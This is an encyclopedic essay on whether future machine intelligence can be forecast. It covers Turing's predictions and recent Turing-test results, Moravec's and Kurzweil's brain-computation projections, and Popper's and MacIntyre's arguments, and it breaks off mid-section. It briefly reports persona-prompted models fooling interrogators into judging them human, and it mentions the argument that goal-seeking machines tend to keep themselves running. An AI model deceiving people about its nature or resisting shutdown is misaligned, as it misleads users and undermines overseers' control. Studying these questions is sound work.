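# Can the nature of future machine intelligence be foreseen? The limits of long-range forecasting

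## What a forecast of machine intelligence can be about

A forecast of machine intelligence can be about how powerful future computers will be, what they will be able to do, or how they will think. Scientists, engineers and futurists have made such forecasts since the first electronic computers. They disagree about how far ahead anyone can predict, especially about how machines will think.

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) contains forecasts of all three sorts. In it, Alan Turing, a British mathematician and a founder of computer science, proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with the question of how well they could do in a game. In this "imitation game", now usually called the Turing test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, one human and one machine, and has to say which is which, while the machine tries to pass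 for the human. Turing expected that in about fifty years programmers could get computers with a storage capacity of about 10^9 binary digits to play so well that an average interrogator, after five minutes of questions, would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of choosing correctly. This prediction combines a forecast about the size of machines with one about their success at a task. Later in the paper, he described how such a machine would acquire its abilities. It would start as a "child machine" and learn, and its teacher would often not know what was going on inside it.

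### How Turing's forecasts turned out

Turing measured storage by counting states. A machine with 2^n possible states has a storage capacity of n binary digits, or bits. The computer then running at Manchester had a capacity of about 165,000 bits, so reaching 10^9 bits (125 megabytes) meant increasing it about six thousand times. He based the figure on estimates of the brain's storage, which ranged from 10^10 to 10^15 bits. He leaned towards the low end, supposed that most of the brain's storage was used to store visual impressions, and said he would be surprised if the game needed more than 10^9 bits.

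Gray (1999), a Microsoft database researcher, assessed the storage forecast in the lecture *What Next?* just as it fell due, and called it "astonishingly accurate, if a little pessimistic". The typical computer of the day had the capacity Turing had predicted. His figure looks less accurate as an estimate of how much storage the game requires. LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the programs that eventually passed, has 405 billion adjustable numbers. At sixteen bits each, they take up about 6.5 × 10^12 bits, several thousand times Turing's figure. Perhaps a much smaller program could also pass, since nobody has shown that it couldn't.

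Turing's forecast about the imitation game had not come true by the date he gave, though he later put the date much further off, "at least in a hundred years time". In the 1990s the nearest thing to his experiment was the Loebner Prize, a yearly contest for conversation programs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, the entrants came nowhere near his standard, and fairly crude questioning exposed them all. In *The Status and Future of the Turing Test*, Moor (2001) concluded that the 2000 contest had disconfirmed the 70 per cent prediction. At the 2008 contest, no machine fooled 30 per cent of judges in paired conversations, according to *Testing Turing's five minutes, parallel‐paired imitation game*. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman fooled 33 per cent of the judges at one event, and some people claimed that it had passed the test. But another program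 had fooled half its judges in 1991, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both trials were too small to establish anything about an average interrogator.

A large language model is a neural network, a program made of many simple units whose connections adjust during training. It learns to predict text, and its makers usually train it further to follow instructions and do tasks. These models produced the first strong results in the game, but in an easier, two-player version, in which the interrogator talks to a single partner and says whether it is human. *Who are you?* (2026) describes an online game of this kind with over 1.5 million players, who had two minutes each and recognised a machine as a machine only 60 per cent of the time. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) found that people given five minutes judged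 OpenAI's model GPT-4 to be human 54 per cent of the time and actual humans to be human 67 per cent of the time.

Turing's three-player game is harder for the machine, because the interrogator can compare it directly with a person. The same two cognitive scientists ran that game in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), released in 2025 and published in May 2026. In the study, 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants played 1,023 games of up to five minutes. Some models received little more than an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, plus background about the game and recent news. Others were also told to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, the researchers included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that runs on hand-written rules.

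| Machine player | Interrogator took it for the human | Interrogator chose correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 73% | 27% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with persona | 56% | 44% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 21% | 79% |

Four of the six machines fall below Turing's threshold of 70 per cent in the right-hand column, about twenty-five years after the date he gave. Jones and Bergen applied a stricter standard, that interrogators should do no better than chance, and only the two models with a persona met it in both groups of participants. Results were similar in fifteen-minute games, where interrogators took GPT-5 for the human 59 per cent of the time and LLaMa 56 per cent. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a pass in Finnish. Turing's threshold was undemanding, however. ELIZA, a program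 from the 1960s, came within seven points of it, and within three among the online participants.

Gray predicted when a machine would pass the Turing test better than Turing did. In 1999 he thought that software was not on course to pass within ten years, but that some machine would pass within fifty. Both judgements have held, though they left a forty-year range.

Turing's forecast about learning began with an estimate of how long it would take to program the machine by hand. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at that rate for fifty years would produce roughly 10^9 digits, enough to fill the machine if they threw nothing away. He wanted a quicker method, and suggested writing a simple program resembling a child's mind, with little mechanism and "lots of blank sheets", and then educating it. Part of the teaching would use rewards and punishments,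 with the machine becoming more likely to repeat what preceded a reward and less likely to repeat what preceded a punishment. The experimenter would try one child machine after another and keep those that learned well. The teacher would supply the machine's aims. In Turing's example, the machine has accepted that whatever the teacher says is true, and it starts its homework when told to. He added that the machine could still make mistakes in the skills it had learned, and that the teacher could predict its behaviour only to some extent.

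Turing got much of this right. Large language models acquire language from the statistics of text and from reward signals, and nobody programs their abilities in by hand. Users find out by trial what the models will do. Jones and Bergen, for example, arrived at their persona after trying five prompts on seven models. Turing was wrong about how the machines would be taught. He supposed that their education would take about as much work as a human child's, with a tutor giving orders, but language models learn mostly from an enormous stock of existing writing. He was partly right about where the machines would be strong and weak. He expected interrogators to set sums and chess problems, and thought the machine would have to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic to avoid being identified by its accuracy. Interrogators actually tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent of games and made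 small talk in 61 per cent. But ignorance did turn out to be a good sign of a human, and a successful machine had to feign it.

### Capacity, performance and cognitive character

Turing's storage figure is a forecast of capacity, which can mean how much a machine stores, how many operations it does per second, or how much each operation costs. The usual unit of computation is the FLOP (floating-point operation), a single arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as one multiplication. LLaMa-3.1-405B needs roughly 800 billion FLOP to produce each word or piece of a word. Turing thought the machines of 1950 were probably already fast enough for the game, but at their speed LLaMa-3.1-405B would have taken years to produce one word.

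Turing's 70 per cent figure is a forecast of performance, meaning what a machine can do as measured by tasks or tests. Researchers mostly measure performance with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, such as exam questions, used to compare AI systems. The imitation game is less standardized because each interrogator asks different questions.

The child machine is a forecast of cognitive character, meaning how a machine learns, what it is good and bad at, and what it pursues.

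These do not always go together, as Jones and Bergen's results show. ELIZA and GPT-4o without a persona were judged human about equally often, at 23 and 21 per cent, though ELIZA is a small set of rules that ran on 1960s hardware and GPT-4o is a huge trained network. Some interrogators judged ELIZA human because they did not think an AI would be so rude. By contrast, the same GPT-4.5 network went from 36 to 73 per cent when it was told what sort of person to be. Benjamin Bergen commented in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models are able to appear human but less able to figure out what that would take. This is a fact about their cognitive character that one could not learn from their size alone.

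### What makes a forecast gradable

People could grade Turing's forecast about the imitation game because it included numbers. To be fully gradable, a forecast needs a date, a probability, a baseline to beat, and an outcome clear enough that people who disagree about AI would agree on whether it had happened.

A forecast can be shown wrong only if it gives a date and a clear outcome. Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of past AI predictions for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, quotes two forecasts from a 1957 talk by Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research. Simon said that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, and that "in a visible future" machines would handle a range of problems as wide as the human mind's. The chess forecast had failed by the end of 1967, and IBM's Deep Blue did not beat the world champion until 1997. The second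 forecast cannot be shown wrong, because a defender can always reply that the future in question is not visible yet. If machines do come to cover the whole range, Simon will seem to have been right whatever the year. Only the chess forecast is counted as a blunder, even though it gave its audience more information.

A forecast can have a date and still be too vague to judge right or wrong. Turing predicted that by the end of the twentieth century, educated opinion would have changed so much that one could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. When that date came, Gray observed that few people called computers intelligent. But someone who had heard chess players talk about what the computer was "thinking" could have judged the same forecast correct.

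In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues suspect that most past forecasts in the field did badly because they were about machine intelligence in general, which has no agreed measure. They give chess as an exception. In a 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onwards, extended the line, and correctly forecast that a program would beat the world champion in 1997. Their forecast used a good measure, but it also had a forecast horizon (the time between making a forecast and the date it is about) of two years, compared with fifty for Turing's.

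The 70 per cent in Turing's forecast describes how well interrogators would do. He expressed his own confidence only as "I believe". Grading a forecast requires the forecaster's own probability, because someone who thought an event 55 per cent likely should be marked down less if it doesn't happen than someone who was certain. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 per cent of those who answered expected computers with adult human intelligence within twenty years, 32 per cent in twenty to fifty years, and 42 per cent later still. As Muehlhauser notes, nobody seems to have asked them how sure they were.

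A forecast stated as a probability is easy to score. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 90 per cent chance scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it does not. The average over many forecasts is far more informative than any single score.

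The crudest baseline is to always answer "50 per cent", which scores 0.25. A fairer one is the forecast that a person with no special insight would make, usually that the present trend will continue. Turing's storage forecast is less impressive against that baseline. He thought 10^7 binary digits practicable with the techniques of 1950. By Gray's figures, computing power per dollar doubled about every seven and a half years before transistors. Fifty years at that rate is nearly seven doublings, or roughly a hundredfold increase, which matches the increase Turing forecast, from 10^7 to 10^9. The match is partly luck, because storage and computing power per dollar are different quantities. Still, anyone who had that curve could have made much the same forecast. There was no such curve for the imitation game, which no machine had played, or for the inner workings of machines that nobody had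 built.

### The question in its strong and weak forms

Scepticism about forecasting machine minds has a strong and a weak form. The strong form is that nobody can know the cognitive character of a future machine in advance, however good the data. The weak form is that character is harder to forecast than capacity, so forecasters should expect larger errors about character. A single correct forecast of character, made for good reasons, would refute the strong form but not the weak one. Turing's child machine is arguably such a forecast, since he inferred the need for learning from the size of the programming job. But he gave it no date and described it loosely, as both a proposal and a prediction, and a reader who knows what came later can easily pick out the parts that fit.

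People have taken four positions on this question. The first is that computing power follows trends anyone can project, and that intelligence grows with it. Its best-known defender is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, though people dispute how accurate his predictions for specific years have been. The second is that machine minds depend on ideas nobody has had yet, and that predicting such an idea in detail would mean already having it. The third, argued by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, is that we cannot predict minds smarter than ours because they are smarter. The fourth is that pursuing almost any goal gives a machine certain traits, such as a tendency to keep itself running, so we can deduce those traits before anyone builds it.

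## The view that computing power can be projected and intelligence with it

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Ray Kurzweil both estimated how much computation a human brain does and when a cheap computer would match it. They expected machines to reach human intelligence at about that date or soon after. Neither thought everything about the future was predictable. Kurzweil (2006) granted that some things are hard to forecast, but said he could predict the cost of computing several years ahead and would probably be right.

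### Moravec's estimate of the brain

A brain-equivalence estimate is a figure for the computation a machine would need to match a human brain. Nobody can count a brain's computations directly. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, therefore started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs do a similar job. He measured computing power in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, where an instruction is one basic step such as adding two numbers.

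The retina detects edges and movements at about a million points in the image, roughly ten times a second. Moravec knew from his own work on robots that a program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. The human brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. The sum is therefore:

- Retina: 1,000,000 detections × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
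- Brain: 1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec later redid the scaling by weight. The retina's image-processing circuitry weighs about 0.02 grams and the brain 1,500 grams, a ratio of 75,000. He rounded the resulting estimate up to the same 100 million MIPS.

The figure is for efficient programs that get the same results as the brain's circuits. It allows only 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons, which Moravec thought was probably too few to simulate one.

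The step from the retina to the whole brain is the weakest part of Moravec's argument, and his *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000) calls it "a risky extrapolation". The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg objected that the retina is unusually specialised and flat, and that the densely connected cortex might do much more computing in the same volume. Moravec replied that the error could go either way. Evolution may have packed more computation into the retina than into average brain tissue, because vision is so important and the retina must be thin. But the retina must also be transparent, and evolution may have found better designs for the rest of the brain, which doesn't have that constraint.

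Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. When Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, it examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position. At chess, Deep Blue was therefore equivalent to an ordinary computer running at about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support for his estimate, since nobody has measured the fraction, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded plausible too.

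Language models offer a better check. Llama 3.1 405B does 800 billion operations for each word or piece of a word it produces. A computer of the size Moravec specified could do that about 125 times a second, much faster than people type. His figure looks higher than conversation requires, although conversation is only part of what a brain does.

### From the estimate to a date

Moravec plotted how much computing power $1,000 had bought since 1900. By his figures, that amount doubled every two years after World War II, every 18 months in the 1980s and every year in the late 1990s. Moravec (1998) wrote in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* that the computers used in AI research had reached several hundred MIPS by 1997.

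Suppose computers had 300 MIPS in 1997. To reach 100 million MIPS, they would have to become about 333,000 times more powerful, which takes a little over 18 doublings. They would get there around 2015 if their power doubled every year, around 2024 if it doubled every 18 months, and around 2033 at the older pace of every two years. Moravec forecast that cheap machines would have that much power in the 2020s, and home computers before 2030. These dates are later than yearly doubling would give, although he saw no sign of the pace slowing and thought it might even quicken.

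Errors in estimating how much computation the brain needs change a forecast of this kind only slightly. If the brain needs ten times as much as Moravec thought, the computer needs 3.3 more doublings and arrives three to seven years later. This is a strength, since nobody knows the true figure even to within a factor of ten.

The date depends more on how much people will pay. Moravec noted that the largest supercomputers of 1998 already ran at a few million MIPS, within a factor of a hundred of the brain. But they cost tens of millions of dollars, and he thought nobody would use one to imitate a single human when so many humans were available. He therefore based his forecast on when computing power equal to the brain's would cost about $1,000.

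Moravec's earlier dates had assumed more generous funding. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled thinking in the 1970s that a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could build a powerful enough machine in about ten years, for a few billion dollars. In his 1978 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he suggested that human equivalence might come "perhaps by the next decade". No such project began, and he postponed his predicted date by about forty years.

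### Why ability was supposed to follow power

Moravec linked capacity to performance by claiming that AI improves at the pace at which researchers get faster computers. His main evidence was that AI had stalled. Computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but those running AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS, roughly the power of an insect's nervous system, because researchers had less and less to spend on each machine. They used $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s and $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s.

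After 1990 the computing power available to AI programs doubled yearly, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and the programs began to do things that researchers had failed for decades to make them do. They read printed text and recognised speech, and in 1995 an experimental vehicle crossed the United States, driving itself more than 95 per cent of the time. In computer vision, Moravec could match computing power to ability quite closely. One MIPS was enough to track a white line, 10 MIPS to follow a complex grey patch, and 100 MIPS to follow a road.

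This is better evidence than the chess comparison, because it explains both the failure and the recovery. But Moravec may have picked fields that suited his argument. Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided chess, speech and vision because computing power seemed to be the bottleneck. They worked instead on problems where they thought the bottleneck was programs' lack of knowledge. Progress in chess, speech and vision is a poor guide to progress on those problems.

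Moravec answered that these researchers had made "a giant mistake" by trying to derive intelligence from conscious thought alone. Most of intelligence was unconscious, he said, and needed terabytes of accumulated knowledge as well as trillions of operations per second. Hanson, an economist, then asked whether faster hardware would supply that knowledge. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if researchers suddenly received enormous computers, but maintained that computing power was what limited progress for now. Hanson's question was a good one, because language models got most of their knowledge from text that people had already written, and Moravec could not have predicted the amount of that text from computer prices.

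### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) used the same kind of graph but claimed to explain its shape. He argued that technology, like biological evolution, uses the products of each stage to create the next. Engineers design new computers with the help of existing ones, so better computers lead to faster improvement. As computing gets cheaper, people also spend more on it, which speeds up growth further.

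He put this into a simple model. Let V be the computing power a fixed sum buys and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumed that power is proportional to knowledge, V = aW, and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to the computing power in use, dW/dt = bV. Together these give dW/dt = abW, so knowledge grows exponentially. If spending on computing, N, also grows exponentially, the second equation becomes dW/dt = bNV. The growth rate is then abN, which itself rises exponentially, and Kurzweil called this "double" exponential growth.

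The model's conclusion follows from its assumptions, but these are optimistic. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, knowledge will accumulate more slowly than the model predicts. Kurzweil supported the model mainly by its fit to data on 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. Computing power per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

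Critics of such projections often point out that exponential growth runs out, as when rabbits in a new habitat multiply until they have eaten the food. Kurzweil agreed that this happens to any single technology, which improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off in an S-shaped curve. But he argued that when one technology levels off, another takes over. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, described only the fifth technology in the series, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to continue the trend.

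This is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks that progress must end when Moore's law does. But only four past takeovers support it as a law, and nothing in the model guarantees that the next technology will be ready in time.

To get dates, Kurzweil made his own estimate of the brain's computing capacity. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second at each connection, which makes 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. He then fitted a formula for the calculations per second that $1,000 buys in a given year, 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11). It gives 10^9.4 for 2000 and 10^16.0 for 2023, which is close to his figure for one brain. He expected $1,000 to buy the capacity of ten billion brains by 2049. His figures from 2000 onwards assume that computers will increasingly do brain-like calculations at a hundredth of the usual cost or less. He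 estimated that this assumption brings the dates forward by about six years.

Kurzweil distinguished having the capacity of a brain from being intelligent, so he dated intelligence separately. In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he predicted that machines would reach human level by 2029. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that the "Singularity", a transformation of human life through merging with AI, would come around 2045. *AI Impacts' Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of his reasoning by a research group that studies AI forecasts, traces the later date to his calculation that the computers produced each year in the mid-2040s would have a billion times the power of all human brains. The group found no reason for choosing a billion. On the same calculation, the computers produced each year in the early 2030s would already match the power of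 all living human brains, and it is unclear why that would not be transformative too.

Kurzweil kept to 2045 in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), and he still held to both dates in September 2026, according to *itmania.hu's 2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*. The book says computing power per dollar has increased 11,200-fold since 2005. That is a doubling about every 17 months, slower than the yearly doubling he reported in 2001.

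### How much estimates of the brain differ

Moravec's and Kurzweil's figures differ by a factor of 200, and other estimates widen the range. Moravec raised his own estimate over three decades. In the 1970s he compared switching operations in brains and computers. In his 1988 book *Mind Children* he scaled up a figure for the retina by the number of neurons. Ten years later he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

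Sandberg, who replied to Moravec alongside Hanson, estimated the computing power of the cortex from the number of signals it carries. He grouped its neurons into about 10^8 columns, each linked to 1 per cent of the others, which gives 10^14 links. At 100 signals per second on each link and one instruction per signal, the total is 10^16 instructions per second.

Open Philanthropy commissioned a much more thorough investigation. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four estimation methods. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain.

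| Estimate | Method | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1970s | Switching operations | 10^12 |
| Moravec, 1988 | Retina, scaled by neurons | 10^13 |
| Moravec, 1998 | Retina, scaled by volume | 10^14 |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Four methods compared | 10^15 |
| Sandberg, 1998 | Signals between cortical columns | 10^16 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | Signals at all connections | 2 × 10^16 |

The operations in the table differ somewhat, but by little compared with the range. Much of the disagreement is about what to count. Kurzweil and Sandberg counted the signals inside the brain. Moravec thought this a poor measure, because a brain may need a lot of signalling to get a result that a computer could reach more directly. Kurzweil partly accepted this, and cited speculation that an efficient simulation needs about a thousandth of the computation that the neurons could theoretically do. Dividing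 his figure by a thousand gives 2 × 10^13, which is below Moravec's.

Kurzweil has also been imprecise about the number. In the interview *Science Friday's ‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he said he had thought matching humans would take "about a trillion" calculations per second. He probably meant a trillion per dollar, since the graph he was describing showed that eight dollars already bought a trillion. On that reading, $1,000 would buy 10^15 calculations per second, a twentieth of his earlier figure.

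The table's values span a factor of 20,000, or about 14 doublings. These take 14 years at one doubling a year and 29 years at one every two years. This range hardly matters to the question of whether machines will have the brain's capacity within a century, but it matters a lot to a forecast as exact as 2029.

### Where the program would come from

A computer as powerful as a brain still needs a program. In 1998 the AI researcher Alexander Chislenko argued that even if people could already model the intelligence of a small insect, with a million times more memory and speed in forty years "all we'll get is a lot of very fast insects". Going further would take better design methods, which would have to come from slow humans or automated evolution. Wlodzislaw Duch, who also commented on Moravec's paper, recalled that Japan's Fifth Generation project had advertised how many logical inferences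 its machines would make per second but had achieved little.

Some people in the field thought that hardware was not the obstacle. John McCarthy, a founder of AI and Moravec's adviser, believed in the 1970s that existing computers were sufficient and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec remembered him joking that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins.

Kurzweil accepted part of the objection, calling hardware "necessary but not sufficient". He and Moravec both expected human-level machines some years after the hardware. Kurzweil predicted an affordable brain's worth of computing around 2023 and human-level machines by 2029. Moravec predicted the computing before 2030 and, in *Rise of the Robots*, the intelligent robot by 2040. They could not have worked out the length of these gaps from the price curve, so their confidence about software had to come from somewhere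 else.

Moravec thought that engineers would find the program by trial and error. He estimated that evolution produced human intelligence in at most about 10^18 "survival experiments", through small steps that were each useful in themselves. He thought engineers could repeat the process faster, looking at real brains when they needed a hint. He claimed that this approach required no great theories or insights.

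Moravec illustrated the idea for Hanson with a model. A thousand researchers each have a 100-MIPS computer, and the cost of computing halves every year. Each researcher's computer reaches 100 million MIPS in year 20. If funders dismissed all but ten researchers and spent the savings on hardware, each would have a $10 million machine and reach that power by year 14. But Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time. Hanson replied that the model was incomplete without the number of trials needed and the cost of each one. Hanson was right, and the gap is serious, because those numbers would give a date for the program. The count of evolution's experiments does not supply them either, because each experiment was an animal's whole life in a real environment, and an engineer would have to pay for any substitute.

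Moravec also expected programs to rely more on learning as computers grew more powerful, and programs that read printed text had already begun to do so. Around 1990, when computers reached 10 MIPS, these programs used features that programmers had defined by hand. Above 100 MIPS, they could learn unfamiliar typefaces from examples. Moravec predicted that manufacturers would train robot minds on computers perhaps a thousand times more powerful than any a robot could carry, then copy the results into every robot. Companies now produce language models in much this way. Learning has turned out to be the best answer to Chislenko, because more computing power made a different kind of program possible as well as making the old kind run faster.

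However, the need for training makes the dates harder to project. Moravec's 100 million MIPS is the computing power needed to run an already trained mind, and training one takes far more computation. The Biological Anchors report, which Open Philanthropy circulated in 2020, tried to estimate the computation needed for training too.

Kurzweil's preferred source for the program was the brain. He expected scientists to scan it in increasing detail, work out the methods each region uses, and reproduce them in computers. Blood-cell-sized robots travelling through the brain's capillaries would do the scanning, and he expected them to exist by about 2030. He thought the task was manageable because the brain's initial design has to fit in the genome. He estimated that the genome, without its repetitions, holds about 100 million bytes, roughly the size of Microsoft Word. He cited Lloyd Watts's working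 computer model of part of the human hearing system as an early success.

The small size of the genome doesn't guarantee that the brain's design will be easy to work out, since a short program can still be very hard to discover. Kurzweil argued that brain scanning and modelling were improving exponentially, but AI Impacts noted that he never measured their progress in years or compared it with that of hardware. He had a starting point, a rate and an estimate of how much was needed for computing power, but only a rate for understanding the brain.

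Moravec said he would be wrong if robots continued to lack some animal or human skill after their computers matched the power of a whole brain, because ability would then depend on something besides power. This is a fair test in principle, but, like Simon's second forecast, it has no deadline.

### What the machines would be like

Both men then described the minds they expected. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) predicted four generations of robots with abilities like those of increasingly complex animals. The dates below come from that essay, and the computing power figures come from his later writing.

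| Generation | Power in MIPS | Animal | Expected | How it would behave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5,000 | Lizard | 2000–2010 | Follows fixed programs and cannot adapt |
| Second | 100,000 | Mouse | 2010–2020 | Learns from rewards and punishments |
| Third | 5 million | Monkey | 2020–2030 | Rehearses tasks in a simulated world |
| Fourth | 100 million | Human | 2030–2040 | Reasons and generalises |

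He described these in some detail. A first-generation robot that bangs its elbow on a cabinet while cooking keeps banging it until somebody changes the program. A second-generation robot has a "pain" system, which makes it less likely to repeat whatever it did before the collision, and a "pleasure" system that responds to things like charged batteries and finished jobs, so it gradually learns to use its other arm. A third-generation robot practises the recipe in simulation and avoids the collision the first time it cooks. It also has a simple inner life. If asked why there are candles on the table, it might reply that its owner likes candlelit dinners and that it likes to please its owner.

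Moravec's forecast describes the cognitive character of future machines and even the order in which they will acquire their strengths, with perception and movement first and reasoning last. He had a serious argument for expecting perception to be harder for machines than reasoning. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and evolution has made them extremely good at it, while abstract reasoning is recent and humans do it badly. That is why a computer could play grandmaster chess when robots could barely pick up the pieces. But the greater difficulty of perception doesn't mean that machines must master it before they can reason well, and Moravec himself expected conventional AI researchers to develop reasoning programs separately and join them to the robots later.

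In his first book, written in the 1980s, Kurzweil found it difficult to see past the point at which machines became more intelligent than humans, but by 2001 he believed he could. He expected the new minds to be human-like, with emotional understanding and artistic ability, because engineers would copy their designs from the brain. They would need real or virtual bodies to avoid becoming depressed. They would also have the advantages of computers, such as speed, exact memory and the ability to pass on a skill by copying it. He predicted that by the 2010s computers would read and understand documents on their own, and people could then have them read all the world's literature.

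Moravec and Kurzweil projected nearly the same growth in computing power but predicted different minds, because they disagreed about where the program would come from. In 1991 Moravec considered imitating the nervous system and rejected it as too slow, while Kurzweil called it the most compelling route. If Kurzweil was right about the method, a forecaster could learn a good deal about future machines by studying people. A forecaster would have much less evidence if the program came from trial and error and learning. Moravec expected that as a working program filled its memory with detail, even its programmers would lose their understanding of how it worked.

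## The view that undiscovered ideas cannot be foretold

Moravec and Kurzweil could only guess where the program for a machine mind would come from. The philosopher Karl Popper had already argued that such guesses can never become scientific predictions. On this view, nobody can now work out the nature of future machines if it depends on ideas that nobody has had yet.

### Popper's argument

Popper was writing about politics. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he attacked "historicism", his name for the belief that history follows laws or trends from which a scientist can foretell its course. Karl Marx's theory that capitalism must give way to socialism is an example. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, reconstructs the argument from Popper's own summary:

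1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theory of history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. So historicism, which needs such a theory, fails.

The claim that knowledge influences history is hard to deny. McDonough illustrates it with the English economist Thomas Malthus, who predicted that population growth would soon lead to mass starvation. Malthus relied on the science of his day and could not have known how much people would later learn about producing food.

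The decisive claim is that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge. Popper's short defence was that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". In *Can we predict the future course of history?*, the blogger naimisha_forest uses the internet as an example. If someone in 1957 had had a clear idea of how the internet would work, that idea would have been part of the knowledge of 1957.

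Popper admitted that this was not a proof, but said he had a formal one, which he published in *The Open Universe* (1982). He meant it to show that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. Suppose that at eleven o'clock a computer starts to predict exactly what state it will be in at noon. It has to describe its starting state and then trace everything it will do in the next hour, including making the prediction. Describing the starting state takes time, and tracing its own steps takes at least as long as performing them, so it finishes after noon. Popper applied the same reasoning to groups of predictors who share their results, and concluded that no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge. An outsider might be able to, but would have to know nearly everything the society knew and think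 faster.

This reasoning works for complete predictions, but partial ones can be much quicker. A program that has just begun to calculate the billionth digit of pi can display an estimate that it will finish in about ten minutes and that the answer will be between 0 and 9, but it can't display the digit itself until it finishes.

Popper accepted that his argument does not rule out all predictions. Economists can still predict that certain developments will follow under certain conditions, and the argument applies to history only as far as new knowledge affects it. A forecaster could also make conditional predictions about machine minds without knowing whether anyone will build them. One such prediction is that a machine that learns only from examples will do worse at whatever is rare in those examples.

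### MacIntyre's wheel

The Scottish philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre developed an example of Popper's in *After Virtue* (1981). Someone in the Old Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. A companion asks what a wheel is. The forecaster describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, and then realises that nobody will invent the wheel in the future, because describing it has already amounted to inventing it. MacIntyre concluded that the notion of predicting a radically new concept is incoherent.

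An obvious objection is that Jules Verne wrote about flying machines and submarines long before engineers had good ones. MacIntyre replied that a flying machine is new but not radically new, since anyone who knows about birds and machines can combine the two ideas. He also excluded lucky guesses. Mother Shipton, a legendary English prophetess, may have foretold aeroplanes in the sixteenth century, but she had no rational grounds for doing so.

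The argument is easier to defend if it is restricted to radically new concepts, but it is then harder to apply, because nobody can tell beforehand whether a future invention will need such a concept or only a combination of old ones. Even the wheel is a doubtful example of a radically new concept, since a person who had moved a heavy stone on rolling logs already had much of the idea.

MacIntyre also argued from mathematics that a program able to name some of the theorems mathematicians will prove in the next ten years would need a procedure for telling provable statements from unprovable ones. The logician Alonzo Church had shown in 1936 that no such procedure exists for arithmetic. But Church's result only rules out a procedure that gives the right answer for every statement. A program could still be right about some statements, or give accurate odds. Most number theorists, for example,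 correctly believed Fermat's last theorem long before Andrew Wiles proved it in 1994.

### Applying the argument to machine minds

Suppose the way a future machine thinks depends on a learning method that nobody has found. To work out the machine's strengths, weaknesses and aims from that method, a forecaster would have to describe the method precisely enough to reason about it, and anyone who could do that would already have discovered it. Forecasters therefore cannot fully describe these traits before the method is discovered.

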